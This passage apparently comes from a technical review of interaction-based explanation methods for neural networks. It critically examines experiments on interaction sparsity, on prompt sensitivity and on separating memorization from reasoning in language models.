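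| Efficiency (with linearity) | A full account of the output | Reliability about small changes | Correct predictions of what a change would do | Bilodeau and colleagues |
| Recourse sensitivity | Advice that works | Robustness | Similar advice for similar people | Fokkema and colleagues |
| Success (with feasibility) | An answer to every query | Sceptical validity | A guarantee that the decision changes | *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* |
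| Equivalence (with success and non-triviality) | One explanation for a whole class | Feasibility | Explanations that refer to the present input | *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* |
| Efficiency | A full account of the output | Zero for locally flat features | No credit where small changes do nothing | Taimeskhanov and Garreau |
| Null player (with efficiency and linearity) | No credit for features the model ignores | Symmetry even for unequal values | Equal treatment of interchangeable features | Taimeskhanov and Garreau |
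| Identity (three or more sources) | No redundancy between independent sources in a copy of them | Nonnegative parts | Parts that we can read as amounts | Rauh and colleagues |
| Target chain rule (with re-encoding invariance) | Consistent totals when we learn a target in stages | Nonnegative parts | Parts that we can read as amounts | Matthias and colleagues |

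## Masking experiments on how few interactions reproduce a model

AND interactions provably match the masked outputs of any function exactly, so their accuracy in predicting those outputs is not evidence about trained networks. Ren and colleagues used several kinds of explanation to predict the masked outputs of a network trained on television news data. The mean squared error was 125.5 for Shapley values, 182.0 for Shapley-Taylor scores with a top order of two, and about 10⁻¹¹ for AND interactions, where the only error came from the computer's rounding.

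In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) raised the concern that the interactions studied in their own research programme might be only a mathematical transformation of the model's outputs. The testable claim is sparsity, meaning that a short list of interactions is enough to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs.

### How short the list is

The broadest test is the one that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026.

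| Models | Inputs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Four image classifiers (VGG-16 and three ResNets) | 1,000 photographs | Ten blocks of the image |
| Language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 100 sentences | Ten words or phrases |
| PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes | 100 motorbikes | Nine parts, such as the seat |

Ten features give 1,024 masked inputs and 2,048 candidate effects, with one AND effect and one OR effect for each set of features. Zhang and colleagues minimized the L1 norm as before, with a tolerance of 2% of the average difference between the full and fully masked scores, and called an effect salient if it was larger than the tolerance. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models and stayed fairly stable as the models got larger.

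They then kept only the 100 strongest effects and a constant. These matched the masked scores with an R² of 0.997, and the typical error was about 5% of the scores' standard deviation.

This result is slightly less impressive than the figure of 2,048 candidates suggests. There are twice as many candidate effects as scores to match, so an exact fit never needs more than half of them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a list as short as 100. If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers, even the best 100 effects would almost certainly explain less than three quarters of their variance.

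At the other extreme, if each of ten words adds a fixed amount to the output, ten effects are enough to reproduce it. So a high R² could come mostly from single-word effects. Fitting those effects alone would show how much the interactions add to R².

### The criteria behind the sparsity proof

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for sparsity. Let v̄(k) be the average score over all masked inputs with exactly k visible features. Their two criteria are:

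- Monotonicity: v̄(k) increases with k.
- Smoothness: |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n for every k, where C is a constant.

They bound the number of salient effects by M/(ηε), where ε is the tolerance and M is the smallest total effect, summed by order, that can reproduce the averages. η is the share of the effects that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel. Every salient effect is larger than ε, so their number can't exceed the total size of all effects divided by ε. The bound uses M/η in place of that total. If ten words each add 0.1 to the score and ε is 0.02, then M is about 1 and η is 1, so the bound is about 50, although ten effects are enough.

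The two criteria alone don't guarantee sparsity, because the bound also depends on η. Suppose we add a random number to each masked score in this example, with the numbers chosen to sum to zero across inputs that have the same number of visible words. The averages don't change, so both criteria still hold and M stays the same. But if the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the AND interactions become so large that η falls to about 0.002. The bound then exceeds 25,000, far more than the number of candidates.

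Zhang and colleagues measured η rather than deriving it. It averaged 0.376 for language models and exceeded 0.1 on 96.6% of their inputs, while for image models it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 on 86.9%. But computing η requires the interactions themselves, so the bound does little to predict sparsity in advance.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier proof that also assumed monotonicity. Its other assumptions were that interactions above a certain order are zero and that the average score doesn't fall too sharply under masking. On three language models with up to 7 billion parameters, 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences satisfied monotonicity. The models had about 30 to 50 salient interactions per sentence, compared with bounds of about 180 to 290.

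Sentences that violated monotonicity had somewhat more interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still few out of 1,024. Monotonicity is therefore not necessary for sparsity. The percentages may overstate how often the assumption holds, because Ren, Gao and colleagues discarded sentences on which the model had low confidence or predicted a word like "the".

They list several functions whose interactions are not sparse. One function equals 1 when the number of visible features is odd and 0 when it is even. With ten features, it has 1,023 nonzero AND interactions, with absolute values from 1 to 512. The same function can be written as a constant plus one other effect using the parity functions in *SPEX*. Sparsity therefore depends on the type of effect we look for as well as on the model.

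### Choices that affect the count

The value used to mask an input is one such choice. Ren and colleagues state that sparsity depends on these baseline values as well as on the network, and they adjusted the values within a narrow range to make the interactions sparser. On the television news data, the adjusted values produced fewer strong interactions than ordinary averages did.

The AND-OR fit is also designed to produce short lists of interactions. Chen and colleagues found that it gives sparser interactions than the plain AND formula, so some of the sparsity comes from the fit. Not all of it does, since Ren and colleagues needed only 10 to 100 plain AND interactions to approximate most of their networks. Each count from the fit is the length of the shortest list that the search found, and a different list may work just as well, as the ties between equally sparse explanations showed.

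The choice of features may matter more. Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand, and for images they took the ten blocks with the strongest activation. The rest of the prompt or image always stayed visible. In the three-feature example, suppose we mask only features 1 and 2 and leave feature 3 visible. The third-order interaction disappears, and the interaction between features 1 and 2 becomes 6. If we mask only feature 3, it has an effect of 4 and no interactions. A short list of simple interactions can therefore hide complicated ones that involve the parts that are never masked.

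Using handwritten digits, Ren, Gao and colleagues enlarged the image regions from 3×3 to 5×5 and 7×7 pixels and saw no clear change in sparsity. This tests feature size but not the effect of leaving most of a prompt visible.

Testing every combination of masked words would avoid the problem, but a thirty-word prompt would take more than a billion runs of the model. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, point to faster methods, including *SPEX*, that exploit sparsity. For one of them, the work required grows roughly as nK log n, where K is the number of important interactions. These methods assume that few interactions matter, so a short list of interactions doesn't show that the assumption is true. Accurate predictions for masked inputs left out of the fit would be better evidence.

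### Untrained networks and random functions

The natural control is to repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the list of interactions were just as short, sparsity would not reflect anything the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random functions in their main text.

The nearest results come from studies of training. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) and *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) report that untrained networks mainly have interactions of medium order, and that the first phase of training removes most of them. But with ten features, for example, 252 of the 1,024 possible interactions have order five, more than any other order. Total strength would therefore peak at medium order even if all the effects were equally strong, so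 we can't infer from this pattern how many effects it takes to reproduce an untrained network.

Ren, Gao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a string of ten digits contained an odd number of ones. The network violated their assumption about masking by a wide margin. They used an exponent, p, to measure how sharply the average score fell with masking. It was between 9.9 and 19.7 for this network and between about 0.9 and 1.5 for the language models. This supports their account of when sparsity should fail, although p does not measure the number of interactions.

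The earlier calculation of how strongly interactions amplify noise in the masked scores gives no reason to expect a purely random function to be sparse. This rules out the claim that every function has a short list of interactions, but an untrained network may still have one, because its outputs may also vary smoothly under masking.

Li and Zhang varied the training data instead. They gave random labels to part of a data set on indoor location, trained networks on it, and checked whether the same interactions recurred in different inputs. Interactions recurred less with more random labels, and also with noise in the inputs. This is better evidence than a short list of interactions alone, because it links the interactions to what the network could learn.

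### Transfer between inputs and models

For each of two networks, Zhang and colleagues collected the 100 interactions most often salient in one category. On average, these covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face with glasses and 68.7% in a motorbike. Both tests used nine parts per object, which allow at most 90 AND and OR effects of order one or two. A list of 100 could include all of them, so high coverage could simply mean that most salient interactions involve one or two parts.

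The same issue affects comparisons between models. Li and Zhang found that 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network trained for the same task, and that stronger interactions transferred more often. For randomly chosen sets, the overlap was usually below 5%, but those sets could contain any number of features. If two models each have 20 salient interactions among the 55 sets of one or two features, the expected overlap by chance is about 36%. A fairer control would draw random sets of the same sizes as the salient ones.

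Lou, Yan and colleagues compared pairs of language models predicting the same word, using 20 prompts from each of two collections of text. On average, a model shared 2 to 22 salient interactions with the other model in its pair and had 58 to 78 of its own. The shared interactions were stronger, though, and among the more advanced models they accounted for 61% to 77% of the score.

That percentage depends on how Lou, Yan and colleagues count effects that cancel. Suppose the shared effects add 3 to the score, while the others add 5 and subtract 4. The unshared effects add a net 1, so the formula assigns 75% of the score to the shared ones. By absolute size, the shared effects make up 3 out of 12, or 25%. Lou, Yan and colleagues regard the cancelling effects as similar to noise, but such effects can also reflect real evidence for and against a word.

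Simple interactions also generalize better to new data. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a data set and compared their interactions. More than 70% of the first-order effect appeared in both copies, compared with about 33% of the sixth-order effect. Positive effects generalized better than negative ones (42.7% versus 31.6%). Chance probably explains part of the difference between orders, since ten features form only 10 sets of one feature but 210 sets of six.

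The timing of these changes is harder to attribute to chance. Higher-order interactions weakened early in training and grew again when the network began to overfit, fitting details of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* found that this growth coincided with a widening gap between test and training error. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*. Roughly the first thousand steps mostly removed complex interactions that cancelled one another, and later steps added new ones.

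### Functions with known interactions

None of these experiments can check an interaction against a correct answer. For that, researchers use functions whose interactions they know in advance. Ren and colleagues used functions such as

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆,

where each input is 0 or 1. They also trained two small networks to reproduce functions built from AND and OR. For each index, they took as many top-ranked sets as there were true interactions. The table gives the number of sets in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 is a perfect score.

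| Explained model | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, top order 2 | Shapley-Taylor, top order 3 | AND interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Second set of known functions | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer network | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Five-layer network with skip connections | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The perfect scores are expected because, when every input is 1, the AND interactions of a sum of products are its terms by definition. Shapley-Taylor with a top order of two can't assign an effect to the triple x₃x₄x₅, so its best possible score on the function above is 0.5. The results for the trained networks are more informative, because a network could have learned to produce the right outputs in some other way.

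The choice of index matters much less when the top order is high enough. *TT-FSI* (2026) points out that Faith-SHAP reproduces v exactly if v has no interactions above the top order. Its scores must then equal the AND interactions, because only one set of AND interactions can reproduce v.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates the interactions in the function that generated the data from those in a model fitted to the data, because when an index misses a known interaction, the model may never have learned it. On the true functions, Oh's method recovered the interactions exactly. On fitted models, 86% to 91% of the pairs it ranked highest were real interactions, compared with 91% to 95% for dedicated interaction indices.

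Identifying which two features interact doesn't show how they interact. If masked features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the function "1 or 2" has a pair interaction of −0.25 when both features are 1, because either feature is enough to make the output 1. The function "1 and 2" also has a pair interaction of −0.25 when only feature 1 is 1, because the output is 0 whenever feature 2 is 0. Oh found that interaction values alone never distinguished these two cases. Labels were right 74% to 76% of the time when they also used each feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features.

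These tests are much easier than explaining a large language model because they involve few features and the function can usually handle masked inputs normally. A sentence with baseline embeddings in place of words is unlike anything in a language model's training data, so good recovery on tabular data doesn't show that masking works for text. The largest language models in the sparsity and transfer experiments have about 14 billion parameters, and Lou, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test larger models or closed frontier models.

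A closer test would be to fine-tune a language model so that a chosen combination of words changes its answer by a known amount, and then see which indices detect that combination. The results still might not apply to interactions a model learns by itself, which may be weaker than a planted one and spread over many more words.

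## Experiments on language models with premises and reworded prompts

The first experiment to use condition dependence and variable independence covered only ten prompts, which Lou and colleagues wrote by hand and tested in ten equivalent versions each. With ten question words as features, each prompt takes 1,024 runs per version and another 1,024 for the bare question, for a total of about 113,000 runs per model.

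To compare models, they added up the absolute sizes of all effects of one kind and divided by the total for all three kinds:

| Model | Foundational | Reasoning | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 39.1% ± 7.0 | 7.4% ± 3.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 49.6% | 42.8% ± 3.3 | 7.6% ± 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0% | 45.2% ± 7.1 | 7.8% ± 4.0 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations, and each foundational share is the remainder. Lou and colleagues conclude that all three models reason substantially from the premise, GPT-3.5-Turbo most of all, and that the low chaotic shares indicate good internal representations.

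### What ten prompts can support

The ranking of the models is uncertain. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the ten prompts, the gap of 6.1 percentage points between OPT-1.3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo is only about 1.9 times its standard error, and the other gaps are even smaller relative to their standard errors. All three models received the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but Lou and colleagues report the shares only as averages. The chaotic shares differ by less than half a point, far too little to distinguish the models.

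The prompts also don't require much reasoning. A model could get most of the answers by copying a noun from the premise, because in seven of the ten prompts the answer appears there in the same or nearly the same form. In one, for example, Kate lives in Paris, James lives in the same city, and the model has to name that city. Only two prompts need a calculation, such as the arrival day of a three-day train journey that starts on Friday.

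The reasoning share could be high even if the premise merely disrupted the model. Suppose a pair of words has an interaction of 3 in the bare question and 0 in every version with a premise. The foundational effect is then 3 and the reasoning effect is −3, so reasoning makes up half of the absolute total, although the pair contributes nothing to the final answer. Any added text that disturbed the interactions would do the same. Replacing each premise with an irrelevant sentence would show how much of the 39% to 45% comes from adding text of any kind, but Lou and colleagues do not report this control.

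GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest reasoning share in the table, but this result is also the least reliable, because neither the paper nor the project page of Lou and colleagues explains how they masked words in this model. Replacing the embeddings of masked words requires access to the inside of the model, but OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its programming interface accepts text, not embeddings. Lou and colleagues write that they ran the experiments on an Nvidia A800 chip, which can't be true for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If they used placeholder text instead of replacing embeddings, the masking rule differs between models, and that alone could change the interactions.

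### Cancelled interactions and "Emily plays"

Lou and colleagues also sorted the effects by order. When the models were given only the question, their memorized interactions spanned every order. Adding the premise mainly cancelled these interactions, especially high-order ones, and strengthened or reversed a few low-order ones. Lou and colleagues suggest that the models use the premise to filter out irrelevant memories.

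Averaging could produce part of this pattern without any filtering. Suppose a high-order interaction is just noise with mean 0, independent in the bare question and in each of the ten versions. The average over the ten versions is then close to 0, so the reasoning effect, I(S|E) − I(S|q), is close to −I(S|q). The formulas would count this as the premise cancelling a memory, even though the difference comes only from comparing a single noisy value with an average.

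If all interactions were noise of this kind, each of the three kinds of effect would make up about a third of the total, but the measured chaotic shares are below 8%. Noise can therefore explain only a small part of the cancellation, unless the bare questions are noisier than the full prompts. They might be, since a model has less information without the premise. Averaging over renamed bare questions, as suggested earlier, would settle this.

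In one of the ten prompts, Emily is a pianist's apprentice and the model has to predict what she plays. The interaction between "Emily" and "plays" contributed strongly to the output "piano", and the formulas classified 76% of it as foundational memorization. Lou and colleagues then replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", the name of a famous violinist, and the model's output was "violin".

This shows that memory can override a premise, but the memory is about Joshua Bell, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model associates Emily with pianos. A more direct test would keep Emily and make her teacher a violinist. If the model still answered "piano", the association would be strong enough to cause mistakes.

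The example also poses a problem for variable independence. Renaming is one of the permitted rewordings, so the prompt about Bell counts as equivalent, and the switch to "violin" should count as chaotic. Yet the switch comes from a common fact about the world, which foundational memorization is supposed to cover. The renamed prompts in the experiment use names like Tobias and Tina, which probably keeps the chaotic shares low. Prompts about celebrities could have given much higher shares.

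### Sensitivity to prompt templates in 50 models

Qin and colleagues studied rewording on a much larger scale, in 50 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks and treated the words of each question and its options as features. The rest of the prompt was a template with five versions, which differed only in details such as "Answer:" versus "ANSWER::". These prompts have no separate premise to remove, so the experiment is relevant to variable independence but not to condition dependence.

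For each prompt, Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions so that the strongest has size 1. They keep every interaction whose size exceeds 0.1 under at least one of two templates. If its effects under the two templates are a and b, its sensitivity is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2).

Averaging this over interactions, pairs of templates and questions gives the interaction-based prompt sensitivity, or IPS. It is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. In the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.624 to 0.608, a sensitivity of 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" moved from 0.518 to −0.059, a sensitivity of 2. A move to −0.518 would also score 2, because once an interaction changes sign, the metric ignores how large it is afterward.

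The 50 models scored between 1.268 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.752 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Qin and colleagues also counted unstable interactions, meaning those that reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer under both templates. In the case studies where the answer changed, nearly half reversed sign. Across all questions with changed answers, about half did, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

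Four factors lowered the sensitivity:

- Fine-tuning on instructions or dialogue. Almost all tuned models scored lower than their base versions, though OLMoE did not (1.723 after tuning and 1.711 before).
- Size. In the Qwen2.5 series, IPS fell from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. In OLMo 2, it barely moved between 7 and 32 billion.
- A dense architecture, which uses all of the model's parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and they were more sensitive even than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 1.642, compared with 1.568 for Qwen3-4B.
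- Solved examples in the prompt. For most models, the first example made the largest difference.

All four factors mainly stabilized low-order interactions, which were already the most stable, and hardly changed the sensitivity of high-order ones. Measurement error could explain much of this result, which Qin and colleagues call unexpected. They ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors can differ from one template to the next. The question about eggs has 13 words including its options, and an AND interaction among all 13 multiplies the standard deviation of independent errors by about 90. Better training would not remove this error, so high-order interactions could look unstable even in a model that responded identically to every template.

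The search for the sparsest explanation may also add instability. Qin and colleagues use the same kind of search that gave Chen and colleagues two very different explanations of one sentence. Explaining the same prompt twice would show how much of the IPS is unrelated to the template.

Still, the differences between models are probably real. Models with a higher IPS also changed their answers more often, and the ranking hardly depended on the 0.1 threshold. The conclusions also held for open-ended tasks with paraphrased or reordered instructions. The comparison between models is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that most interactions inside a given model are unstable.

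### How a small chaotic share fits with widespread instability

A chaotic share near 8% seems to contradict the finding that most salient interactions are unstable. But the two measures weight interactions differently. Suppose that a model has ten salient interactions and that there are two equivalent prompts:

| Interactions | First prompt | Second prompt | Sensitivity of each | Size of each chaotic effect |
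|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four strong ones | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Six weak ones | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |

Six of the ten interactions reverse sign, so 60% are unstable and the IPS is 1.2. The chaotic effects in either prompt have a total size of 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. The average interactions add up to 4 × 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 43, which is also the combined size of the foundational and reasoning effects if they never have opposite signs. The chaotic share is therefore 3.6/46.6, or 7.7%. If some foundational and reasoning effects have opposite signs, their absolute sizes add up to more than 43, and the chaotic share is below 7.7%.

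IPS gives each salient interaction the same weight and measures its relative change, while the chaotic share depends mostly on the strongest interactions. The chaotic share also measures distance from an average, which for two prompts is half the distance between them.

The experiments also differ in other ways. Lou and colleagues used two small models and GPT-3.5-Turbo on simple sentences, and half of their ten versions differ from the original mainly in a name. Qin and colleagues used exam questions and masked words with a special token, such as the one a model uses for unknown text. Nobody has computed both measures on the same models and prompts, so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the measures and how much from the data.

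The chaotic share is more relevant for predicting how far rewording will move the score, because weak interactions matter little for that purpose. The IPS matters more when telling a user which word combinations a model relied on, because changing the punctuation could considerably alter the list of salient interactions.

### Scores from altered puzzles

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates memory from reasoning without using interactions. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is which from the characters' statements. The memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a small change. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 50 of those 80 after the change, its score is 0.3.

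Some changes, such as using unusual names or reordering statements, affect only the wording. Others replace part of a statement so that the puzzle has a new solution. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles and found scores of around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. The scores were higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did.

Unreliable reasoning can also produce a positive score. A model that solves each version independently with 80% probability would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorized anything. But scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, which is better evidence of memorization.

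Rewording the puzzles follows the idea behind variable independence. The same reasoning should work for both versions, so if a model solves the original puzzle but not the reworded one, this counts as memorization. Condition dependence is not used, because a puzzle without its statements has no answer.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines two requirements in one test. A model that reasons should keep its answer when a question is paraphrased and revise it when a small edit changes the meaning. The two axioms of Lou and colleagues leave out the second requirement. Condition dependence compares a premise with no premise, not with a different premise, so it can't distinguish a model that understood "pianist" from one that responds to any sentence about music.

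Xie and colleagues also found that memorization and reasoning can grow together. As fine-tuning continued, the models memorized more puzzles but also got better at new ones, including puzzles with a different number of people. Shares that add up to 100% can therefore be misleading. If a model's foundational effects grow while its reasoning effects stay the same size, its reasoning share falls even though it reasons as much as before.

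### Directions in activation space and training data

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compute a direction in the space of a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They average the activations over questions that mainly need reasoning and subtract the average over questions that mainly need recall. For one of their benchmarks, they sorted the questions into these two groups using a reasoning score from 0 to 1 that GPT-4o gave each question.

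A question's position along this direction correlated with GPT-4o's scores in two models, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75. Some of this correlation arises because the same scores helped define the direction. The interventions are stronger evidence. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations of Gemma2-9B raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and subtracting it raised accuracy on recall questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. The gains were often much smaller. Mistral-7B, for example, improved only from 20.8% to 21.7% on the same reasoning questions.

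This method conflicts with condition dependence. Hong and colleagues give "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?" as an example of a reasoning question. It has no premise, so under Lou and colleagues' formulas, everything the model does with it would count as memorization. Hong and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean a way of solving problems, while Lou and colleagues use it to mean the effect of added information. The method also doesn't impose variable independence, because rewording a question may move its activations along the direction.

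In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For each token the model writes, they take the 20 most likely candidates. The local memorization score is the rank correlation between these candidates' probabilities and how often each follows the preceding words in the training text. Two similar scores use words from the prompt and from the model's earlier output.

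The local score was the highest of the three for up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors, because one score has to be the highest even if all three are low. A frequent continuation may also be the correct result of reasoning.

The score for words in the prompt is hard to reconcile with condition dependence. If "pianist" in the premise makes "piano" more likely because the words often occur together in the training text, Li and colleagues would count this as memorization. Lou and colleagues would count it as reasoning, because the effect is absent without the premise. Li and colleagues' classification seems closer to what most people mean by memory, though neither method shows what the model would have done without those training examples. Hong and colleagues mention research that defines memorization by whether the answer changes when researchers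 remove similar examples from the training data.

### Renaming and irrelevant context in recent tests

Several tests from 2026 check the assumptions behind the equivalent prompts, measuring accuracy instead of interactions. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the people, places and other entities in a document with fictitious ones. All nine models tested did significantly worse on questions whose answers change with the entities. When the answers stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse, and the change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. Renaming thus matters less when the answer stays familiar. Lou and colleagues kept the target word fixed in nearly all of their renamed prompts, which is another likely reason for their low chaotic shares.

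*RepoReasoner* (2026) found a similar drop for computer code. GPT-4.1-Mini predicted the output correctly on the first attempt for 66.6% of the original programs and 58.8% of rewritten ones with the same logic. The three other models also did worse on the rewritten programs. The paper attributes the drop to memorization, but some of it could come from the new versions' different inputs and outputs, which may be harder to work with.

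Correlations between models are weaker evidence. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models that could complete more of the well-known riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across nine models. But a more capable model might be better at both remembering and reasoning, so the correlation doesn't show that the models solved the riddles from memory.

Irrelevant background had little effect in some tests. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds unnecessary rules to deduction problems while keeping the length of the required reasoning fixed. Most of the open models remained accurate with 32 added rules, and several, including gpt-oss:20b and qwen3.5-9b, solved every problem with 128. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. Neither size nor training for reasoning reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

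The content of the distraction seems to matter more than its length. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning as distracting text became more similar to the question. Making the distracting text longer did not lengthen the reasoning. Among the equivalent prompts of Lou and colleagues, one version mentions Caren's singing, which is unrelated to the question, and another mentions Tom's job, which offers a competing answer. Measuring the chaotic effect separately for each version would show whether the second disturbs a model more, but the published share averages over them.

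Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's interactions change. A model might still solve every problem after 128 extra rules are added, even if its interactions become very different. Qin and colleagues found cases where the interactions were unstable but the answer stayed the same.

Measuring interactions in reasoning models is harder because they write a long text before they answer. The log-odds of the next word don't show whether a distraction made this text longer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of the whole response. These would include the reasoning, but they measure how likely the model is to write the same text again. A model that reached the same answer through different reasoning would get a low score, even though that reasoning might be just as good.
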